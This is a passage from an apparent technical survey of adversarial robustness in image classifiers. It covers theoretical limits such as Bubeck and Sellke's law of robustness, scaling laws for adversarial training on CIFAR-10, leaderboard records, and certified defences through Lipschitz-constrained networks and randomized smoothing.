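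An earlier method, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), adds a third network that detects attacks and adjusts the mixing weights for each image. An attacker can try to fool this detector along with the classifiers, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the defense in *The Odds are Odd*. The designers trained the detector against a version of AutoAttack adapted to their system, which is a better test than the standard version. The leaderboard score of *MixedNUTS* comes from standard AutoAttack, and an attack designed for the mixture might lower it, so the model's clean accuracy is better established than its robustness.

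### How much of the loss is fundamental?

Most of the clean accuracy that robust networks first lost on CIFAR-10 was lost because of the method and the data. Mądry and colleagues' robust network from 2017 is 12.2 points less accurate on clean images than today's best ordinary model. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 is only 5.8 points less accurate than that model, and it withstands attacks on 73.7% of images, compared with 45.8% for the 2017 network. Each result shows that the unavoidable loss at that level of robustness is no larger than the loss measured, but not whether any loss is unavoidable. Nobody knows what clean accuracy is possible at a robust accuracy of 90%.

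The larger losses on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are harder to interpret. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but the same number of training images, so the cause could be too few examples of each class. It could also be finer distinctions between classes that depend on fragile details, and the loss would be fundamental only in that case.

Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable at 8/255, because an attack of that size can sometimes change what a picture shows. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the team's network got wrong, and judged 727 of them invalid. In 39% of those 727, or nearly 3% of the whole test set, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. To score well on such images, a network must still label a picture "horse" after the attack has made it look like something else, and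 learning to do so could make it worse at recognising that other class. Tsipras and colleagues described this conflict, but it seems to affect few images. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.7% to 79.5%.

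## Must robustness be paid for in model size, data and compute?

The CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 has 366 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it processed 500 million images during training. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs. An ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 94.8% clean accuracy with about a tenth of the parameters. Some of the extra size, data and compute may be necessary for robustness under any method, and some may come from inefficient training. Theorems give lower limits on size and data, while the evidence on compute comes from training many networks and extrapolating.

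### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

Solving n equations normally takes n unknowns, so a network with about n parameters can usually fit n training labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes many more. Suppose that each of n training inputs has d values, scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1, and that the labels are partly random. The noise level is the average squared error that this randomness would cause even for the best possible predictor. If a network with p parameters fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

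√(nd/p)

With p = n, this is √d, so somewhere the output changes very steeply. To bring the constant down to about 1, the network needs about nd parameters. For 50,000 inputs with 3,072 values each, that is 154 million parameters instead of 50,000. (The full bound also has a factor for how far below the noise level the fit goes, and it ignores logarithmic terms.)

The proof assumes *isoperimetry*, a form of concentration of measure stated for functions instead of sets. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its output on a random input differs from its average by more than t must be at most

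2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

where c is a constant. A smooth function of a high-dimensional input is therefore almost constant. The spheres, cubes and normal distributions of the 2018 proofs have this property, and so do some curved surfaces. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, so each class of images could have its own.

Leaving out constants, the argument for random labels of +1 and −1 has three steps.

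1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Its average output is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By isoperimetry, the function outputs +1 on a random input with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n training examples have the label +1, and they are independent. The probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters, each stored to a limited precision, can represent about eᵖ different functions. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, eᵖ · exp(−nd/L²). This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L², which means that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

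Bubeck and Sellke also showed that this bound is close to the best possible. On a high-dimensional sphere, random points are nearly always more than 1 apart. A function can therefore store all n training inputs, output the right label at each one and fade to zero at a distance of 1. It needs n(d + 1) parameters and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. But it outputs zero on nearly every new input, so it is useless as a classifier. Having enough parameters makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't make the network accurate or robust on new data.

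### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Applying the law to images requires choosing a value for d. The number of pixels is too high, because images vary in far fewer directions. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, Bubeck and Sellke considered effective dimensions between 15 and 150, which give 0.9 to 9 million parameters. They compared this range with an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes against attacks. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

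The two ranges overlap only partly, and the predicted one is wide because d is uncertain. Still, the prediction is closer to the experimental result than the 60,000 parameters given by the classical rule of one parameter per example. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. Their law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, whereas the experiment measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks.

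In "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry", Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10^10 to 10^11 parameters. They based this on the dataset's 14 million images, each with about 200,000 values, and on a guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude lower than 200,000. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 10^8 to 10^9 parameters. They suggested that good robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet because nobody had trained a large enough network.

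Other reasonable inputs change this estimate a great deal. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters for the full collection of 14 million images. The 1,000-class subset that researchers normally use for robust training has about 1.3 million images and would require only about 50 million parameters at the same dimension. The effective dimension could be higher than 40 for the purposes of the law, since data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Because the estimates range from 50 million to 100 billion parameters, the law can't show whether present networks are too small.

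The leading ImageNet networks have far fewer than 10^10 parameters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) names Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which each have about 200 million parameters, as the larger models used in earlier research. Wang explains that adversarial training is hard to scale up because it requires repeated attacks during training. Swin-L leads the ImageNet table on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 59.7% at 4/255.

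The same table has four ConvNeXt networks of different sizes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023):

| Network | Parameters (approximate) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 74.1% | 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 77.0% | 57.7% |

A sevenfold increase in model size added 8.2 points of robust accuracy and 4.3 points of clean accuracy. This agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's remark that size helps robustness more than it usually helps clean accuracy. But the last doubling added only 1.6 points, so size alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

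### How a smaller network can escape the law

The law applies only if the labels are noisy. Without noise, a small, smooth classifier might fit all the data, such as one that averages pixel values to tell dark images from light ones. Real labels do contain some noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most widely used datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled.

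The law also does not apply to a network if training stops before it fits the noise, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. Early stopping is already the usual precaution against robust overfitting. Networks trained for a long time on the original photographs do fit the noise, and the one that Yang and colleagues trained classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. But the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained saw about 300 million distinct images, most of them only once or twice, so it probably did not memorise their labels. If it had, the law would require 6 billion parameters even at an effective dimension of 20, which is 16 times as many as the network has.

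Bubeck and Sellke proved that compressing a large network into a small one relaxes the law by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the original network. But the Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope anywhere, and a classifier only has to be smooth near the images it will be given. The law therefore does not rule out a small network that is steep only in a few places where no images lie.

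Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption and allowed any distribution of bounded inputs. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order √(n/p), smaller than Bubeck and Sellke's by a factor of √d, so the known requirement for a general distribution is only about n parameters. They point out that networks with about a million parameters, 20 times the number of training images, can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. This is consistent with their bound, and with Bubeck and Sellke's if the effective dimension is about 20. Neither bound proves that any particular size is enough.

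Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on steepness, of the order of n^(1/d), that holds for networks of every size. With enough points in a bounded space, some close neighbours will have different noisy labels, and any function that fits both must be steep between them. The bound matters only when the number of examples, n, is exponentially large compared with the dimension, d. For 60,000 images, n^(1/d) is 1.01 with 784 dimensions and 2.1 with 15. Wu and colleagues conclude that big data can hurt robustness, and suggest using fewer training examples or adding dimensions when a dataset is very large for its dimension. This advice makes sense only for a learner that fits every noisy label. A learner that averages out the noise can use all the data, and more data has helped a great deal on CIFAR-10.

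### From a smooth fit to robustness on new data

Neither version of the law establishes how a smooth fit affects robust accuracy on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke called a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addressed it by comparing a predictor's squared error on attacked training data with its error on attacked new data. Suppose the noise level is 0.09, the clean training error is 0.04, and an allowed attack can move the output by at most 0.05. The attacked training error is then at most (√0.04 + 0.05)², or 0.0625. The error on attacked new data can't be below the noise level, so the gap between the two errors is at least 0.0275.

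This calculation shows that good results on attacked training data can mislead, but not that attacks are the reason. The guaranteed gap comes from fitting noise. It is larger, at 0.05, when there is no attack, and the bound weakens as the attack grows. More and colleagues also found that their overall lower bound on the Lipschitz constant has the same order, n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues' second result, and that their bound for functions with small error also depends on the size of the attack.

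### How many examples does a robust classifier need?

Even a network of the right size may need more examples to learn robustly. As Wu and colleagues recount, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that for a mixture of normal distributions, robust learning under ℓ∞ attacks takes about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning.

A calculation shows why the extra examples are needed. Each input has 10,000 values and belongs to one of two classes. In the first class, each value has a mean of +1 or −1, set by a fixed pattern that the learner isn't given. In the second class, the signs are reversed. Each value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner flips the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

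With a single training example, each weight is its true value of +1 or −1 plus noise five times as large. The errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel when the classifier sums the weighted inputs, so it is right on more than 99.99% of unaltered inputs. An attacker who can change each input value by 0.5 can make the same errors add up, because each change shifts the total in proportion to the size of the weight, including its noise. Accuracy under this attack is practically zero with one example, but rises to about 56% with five, 99.5% with ten and over 99.99% with 25. Accuracy on unaltered inputs hardly changes because it was already close to 100%.

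The factor of √d follows from this. A single example is enough for ordinary learning as long as the noise in each value is below about d^(1/4), which is 10 here. Averaging m examples divides the noise in the weights by √m, so reducing it from about d^(1/4) to about 1 takes roughly √d examples. The classifier with exactly the right weights is accurate and robust in this task, so the only obstacle is a shortage of examples.

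Photographs are not normal distributions, but the CIFAR-10 record does suggest that robust networks were short of data. The table gives the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench for networks with one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, at 8/255:

| Extra training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.1% |
| Additional photographs | 2020 | 65.9% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 64.2% |
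| 100 million generated | 2021 | 66.1% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 70.7% |

Other parts of the training changed over these years, so data doesn't explain the whole rise. But the first two networks come from the same work and differ by nearly nine points. Data can also substitute for size. A ResNet-18 with less than a twentieth of the large network's parameters reached 58.5% with 100 million generated images, more than the large network reached without generated images.

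Generators for CIFAR-10 learn from its own 50,000 training photographs, so the images they produce contain no new observations of cats or trucks. These images still greatly improve robustness, which suggests that the photographs already contained useful information that adversarial training failed to extract directly.

Even with enough examples, finding a robust classifier could take too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2018) that there are tasks in which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples determines it, but no efficient algorithm of a broad class can find it. Using standard cryptographic assumptions, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) described in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* one task in which a robust classifier exists but no fast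 one does, and another in which a fast robust classifier exists but is infeasible to learn. Roughly, each input in such a task can contain the label twice, once unencrypted, where a small change can reverse it, and once in an encrypted form that withstands small changes. The tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that robust features in photographs are hidden in this way. Degwekar and colleagues also proved that any task of this kind would yield a new cryptographic tool, so it would be a little surprising if ordinary images were an example.

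### What one step of adversarial training costs

The computation needed by present methods is easier to measure. Bartoldson and colleagues count it in passes of one image through the network. An ordinary training step costs about three, one forward and the equivalent of two to work out how to change the weights. A step of TRADES with a ten-step attack costs about 27:

- 20 for the attack, since each of its steps needs one pass forward and one back to the pixels
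- 1 to get the output on the unaltered image, which the attack uses for comparison
- 2 to compute the loss on both versions of the image
- 4 to work out how to change the weights, twice the usual cost because there are two versions.

Adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training for the same network and number of images. The difference is larger in practice because robust networks also use more parameters and data.

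### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data. To find one for robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues did 238 training runs, using WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters. They trained the networks on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used seven image sets of differing quality, and nearly every image appeared only once in a run.

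They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when the two match. Their sets ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, the main formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The third, E′, is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, with B′ = 9.89 and E′ = 0.48 for perfect images. For a FID of F, the researchers multiply B′ by (1 + F)^−0.28 and E′ by (1 + F)^0.16, so worse images raise the floor and adding more of them helps less. They then convert the loss L into accuracy with a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. The line fits their runs closely,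 and the loss formula closely matches the results for two sets of images that they left out when fitting it.

They used the law to look for better ways of using compute. The previous record, 70.69%, came from a network with 267 million parameters, which the law implied was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same compute, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%. When the images are good, network size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate. Their largest run set the record of 73.71%.

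That run is also a fair test of the formula, because it used about six times as much compute as any run used in the fit. For 366 million parameters and 500 million images with a FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, for a total loss of 0.695, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73.6%. The formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so the network did slightly better than predicted. The floor makes up four fifths of the predicted loss, so with images of this quality, unlimited parameters and data could remove only the remaining fifth.

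### Extrapolating to 10^30 operations

The table extends the formula, using the published constants and the best split between size and data at each level of compute.

| Training operations | Predicted accuracy, FID of 1.65 | Predicted accuracy, perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10^24 | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| 10^26 | 81.0% | 86.7% |
| 10^28 | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| 10^30 | 82.8% | 88.7% |
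| No limit | 83.7% | 89.8% |

The predicted plateau near 90% and the figure of 10^30 operations both assume perfect images. At 10^30 operations, the best network would have about 3 trillion parameters and train on about 45 trillion images. With the best generator that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the predicted plateau is about 84%. At 10^22 operations, improving the images from an FID of 1.65 to perfection would increase robustness more than using a thousand times as much compute.

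The estimate of 10^30 operations is very sensitive to the target accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy on these attacked images at about 90%, almost exactly where the curve plateaus. Reaching 88.0% takes about 10^28 operations and reaching 89.3% takes about 10^33, so an error of half a point in the target or the plateau changes the estimate by a factor of 100 or more. The plateau is uncertain by more than half a point. A second formula that the researchers fitted to the same experiments has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the plateau at about 87%. If that formula is right, no amount of compute would reach 90%.

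The floor was also estimated from only one family of networks trained in one way. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute it to attacked images that no longer match their labels, and people's mistakes on such images support this. But the fit can't separate the effect of these images from the limits of WideResNets, the TRADES loss or ten-step training attacks. If the method causes part of the floor, a better one could lower it. The researchers similarly conclude that progress requires more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

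### An earlier and gloomier estimate

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 in 2023, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. They grouped the runs by compute, took the best in each group and found that robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.01. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise their best network from 60.1% to 61.5%. The later formula predicts a gain of about 2.5 points for the same increase, starting from the record run of Bartoldson and colleagues, even if the images are no better than today's.

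Much of the difference probably comes from the data. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images, so extra compute went into larger networks, more attack steps and repeated passes over the same images. They noticed that accuracy rose faster with compute when they included the generated images. A small exponent for one way of using compute therefore doesn't establish that every way is inefficient.

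Their law is also unreliable when extrapolated far beyond their runs. With the rounded exponent they published, reaching 90% accuracy would take about 3 × 10^17 times as much compute as their best run. But any exponent between about 0.005 and 0.015 would round to that figure, and the compute needed ranges from about 10^35 times as much at the low end to 5 × 10^11 times at the high end. The power law also has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%.

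They also tried to reproduce a published result of 63.58% with the same architecture, data and loss, but got 59.92% despite careful checking. By their scaling law, closing that gap through scale alone would take several hundred times as much compute. Unidentified details of the training procedure mattered more than any increase in scale available to them.

### The records in 2026

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench rose from 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 65.9% in 2020, 70.7% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record, which still stood in April 2026. Bunzel reported 75.28% for the most robust model, but that was an AutoAttack score, and a stronger attack has since lowered it.

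That model is *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes the finished network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation that suppresses small variations of its features around their average. The operation interferes with gradients. An attack that replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding, reduced the accuracy to 73.10%. This is below the 73.71% of the network without the addition. *MeanSparse* held first place in all four of Bunzel's comparisons, and it has lost all four:

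| Dataset and budget | *MeanSparse* under AutoAttack | *MeanSparse*, best known | Leader in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% |

A few other entries have faced attacks beyond the standard set. *MixedNUTS* reports a version of AutoAttack adapted to its mixture of networks, which lowered its accuracy only from 70.08% to 69.71%, so its robustness is better supported than by the standard score alone. *Stable Neural ODE* (2021) fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators reused attacks made for the network it was built on. For most entries, including the leader, the best known figure is the AutoAttack score. Nobody has reported a lower one to the leaderboard, but nobody may have made a serious attempt. The leader is a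 conventional adversarially trained network with nothing added to obstruct gradients, so a large drop would be surprising.

The extrapolation has hardly been tested since 2024. The leaderboard has no CIFAR-10 or ImageNet entries from 2025 or 2026, and it may be missing stronger models because researchers submit their own. The record could have stayed the same because progress became expensive or because nobody tried to beat it. A run ten times larger than the record would need about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, around a third of the compute used to train Llama 7B, a language model from 2023, so many organisations could afford it. The formula predicts about 76% for such a run with images of the present quality, and a result well above that would show that the predicted plateau is too low.

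There is no comparable scaling law for ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted theirs only to WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and left other datasets and architectures to future work. The leading ImageNet model, a Swin-L, has 59.68% robust accuracy, barely more than the 59.56% of a network with the same architecture from early 2023.

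## Can mathematical guarantees remove adversarial examples?

Robust accuracy measured by attacks can fall when someone builds a better attack, as happened to *MeanSparse*. A certificate is a proof, for one input and one perturbation budget, that the classifier gives the same answer on every allowed version of that input. Attacks search among those versions, so a better attack cannot overturn a valid certificate. An attacker can succeed only by going outside the threat model or by exploiting a mistake in the proof or in the program that computes it.

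*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), stresses that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently mislabels an image, the certificate guarantees that it gives nearby images the same wrong label. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that are both certified and correctly classified.

### Checking every case

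The most direct way to get a certificate is to check the whole network. A ReLU neuron is either on and passes on its total, or off and outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and finding the worst allowed change is easy. An exact verifier works through the possible patterns of on and off neurons until it finds an adversarial example or has ruled out every pattern.

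Suppose an input x can vary between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the score is 1.5 minus both outputs, and the answer changes if the score drops below zero. At most one neuron has a nonzero output for any x, and that output is at most 1, so the score is always at least 0.5 and the answer never changes. A conservative method that needs less computation bounds each neuron separately. Since each output can reach 1, this method can show only that the score is at least −0.5, so it cannot certify that the classifier is robust, even though it is.

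If the allowed changes can switch k neurons on or off, there are up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. Verifiers can skip many of them, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete (Katz and colleagues, 2017, cited by Brau and colleagues), so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods worked on larger networks, but none was feasible for a network good enough to classify ImageNet.

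This hardness result concerns arbitrary networks. A designer can also choose a classifier whose robustness is easy to prove.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Suppose that the Lipschitz constant of a network's list of class scores is L, measured in the ℓ2 norm. If the input moves a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most Lr, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·Lr. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The answer can't change within a distance of

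M / (√2 · L)

For example, if L is 1 and the network's two highest scores are 1.3 for "cat" and 0.5 for the next class, the radius is 0.57, a little more than the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The certificate takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed the scores to make its prediction.

This certificate is useless for ordinary networks. Szegedy and colleagues' figures for AlexNet give a bound of about 790,000, so a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 0.000009. The radius is so small partly because multiplying the layers' constants allows for the worst case, in which each layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the next one does. But the margins of ordinary networks also shrink quickly with distance. Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from a CIFAR-10 photograph. A network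 built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same photograph.

To build such a network, designers make the weight matrices orthogonal, or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, so the layer's constant is exactly 1. Some methods add a penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee that they reach it exactly. Others compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or restrict each training step to the set of orthogonal matrices. The training loss must also reward large margins, because a network with tiny margins has certificates that are valid but too small to be useful.

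The constraint needn't exclude good classifiers, at least with two classes. A two-class classifier can use as its score the distance from the input to the class boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the distance it certifies is the true distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Murari and colleagues that networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant as closely as desired on a bounded region. Some network could therefore certify nearly all the robustness that a two-class classifier has, though the proof doesn't show how to learn that network from a limited number of photographs.

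Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. Their network keeps its weights orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the values one position up, down or sideways and so can't stretch anything. On CIFAR-10 without extra training data, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 (0.42) from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute the drop to robust overfitting. With generated images added to the training data, doubling the network to 512 million parameters raised both figures, to 92.7% and 55.8%.

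This approach is hard to apply to transformers because attention, their core operation, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### When a certificate is wrong

The proofs apply to exact real numbers, but computers round them. A common way to estimate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in one certifier's published code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although there were many adversarial examples within that radius. *LipNeXt* trains in low-precision arithmetic, so Brau and colleagues caution that its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. These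 flaws can be fixed, and Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier and formally verified its code.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for any classifier, however large. It builds a *smoothed classifier* from an existing *base classifier*. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the base classifier on the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

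If the base classifier labels noisy copies with the top class with probability p_A and with the runner-up with probability p_B, Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is 1.16.

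The proof for two classes uses the worst case, a base classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. This classifier loses the vote soonest as the attacker moves the image in that direction. If it labels 99% of noisy copies correctly, its boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away, a distance of 1.16. An attack of length 0.5 moves the image one standard deviation closer to the boundary and cuts the vote to 91%. The vote reaches 50% only at 1.16. Every other base classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. The formula can't be improved if only the two probabilities are known, because the base classifier could be the flat one.

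Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus this limit for p_B.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

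These certificates are therefore statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance that a given radius is wrong. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. A perturbation within the certified radius can't change the smoothed classifier's true answer, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that the program abstains.

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and clean accuracy was 67%. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at a radius of 3, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

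Smoothing and Lipschitz networks are closely related. Brau and colleagues point out that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed vote for a class gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The vote makes a steep network smooth after training, but it requires many passes through the network.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Changing all d values of an image by ε makes a change of Euclidean length ε√d, so dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ guarantee. On a CIFAR-10 image, the radius of 1.16 guarantees robustness to changes of about 5.4/255 per value, which is below the usual budget of 8/255. On a 224 × 224 colour image, it guarantees robustness to only about 0.8/255, while the usual ImageNet budget is 4/255.

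Other kinds of noise don't solve this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each value of an image. They proved that the largest ℓ∞ radius such noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d when σ and the vote are fixed. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the values and compares the total with a threshold. Moving every value by ε shifts the total by εd, which is the effect Goodfellow and colleagues described for linear classifiers. The noise shifts the total by only about σ√d, so an ε of a few times σ/√d is enough to change the result. With σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, the bound is about 2.3/255 for a 224 × 224 image. For CIFAR-10 it is about 16/255, so a better noise distribution could still help there in principle.

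*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the standard deviation of the noise must grow in proportion to √d in at least 99% of the values. This holds for any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. Smoothing therefore cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius much larger than the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that Greg Yang and colleagues described a similar limit in 2020, and tries to ease the problem for ℓ2 certificates by smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces.

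These barriers apply to smoothing, not to every classifier. Both theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every base classifier, and a particular classifier can be much more robust than its vote shows. For example, a classifier that averages an image's values to separate a class with average 0.2 from one with average 0.8 withstands ℓ∞ changes of almost 0.3 in any number of dimensions. The margin argument can prove this directly, because when L is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the certified radius is M/(2L), with no division by √d. However, it is difficult to train an accurate image classifier with a small L in that norm.

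Blum and colleagues also conclude that the required noise eventually overwhelms the useful content of an image, which is too strong if the extra dimensions come from higher resolution. Certifying changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, when the base classifier gives one class 99% of the vote, takes noise with a standard deviation of about 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on a 224 × 224 image. The second figure is far beyond the colour values' range of 0 to 1. But a base classifier can average each 7 × 7 block of the large image into one pixel, which cuts the noise back to 0.75. Cohen and colleagues also observe that larger images tolerate more noise. The barrier may stop a smoothed classifier from using fine detail, but it needn't make large images harder to certify than small ones.

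### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing needs a base classifier that can recognise very noisy pictures, which ordinary networks do badly. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise in a single step, then passed the result to a ready-made classifier for labelling. On its own, the classifier has 88.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). The gradient masking that makes diffusion purifiers hard to evaluate doesn't affect the guarantee, because the proof holds for any base classifier, including a diffusion model and classifier combined.

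Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues improved on this method in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). The diffusion model misjudges the noise slightly, so its output differs from the original picture. They searched for noise that made these errors as harmful as possible and trained the classifier on the results. The table compares their classifiers with the largest versions of *LipNeXt*.

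| Dataset and method | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, *LipNeXt* | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, *LipNeXt* | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, *LipNeXt* | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, *LipNeXt* | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
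| ImageNet, smoothing | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 3.0 | 68% | 29% |

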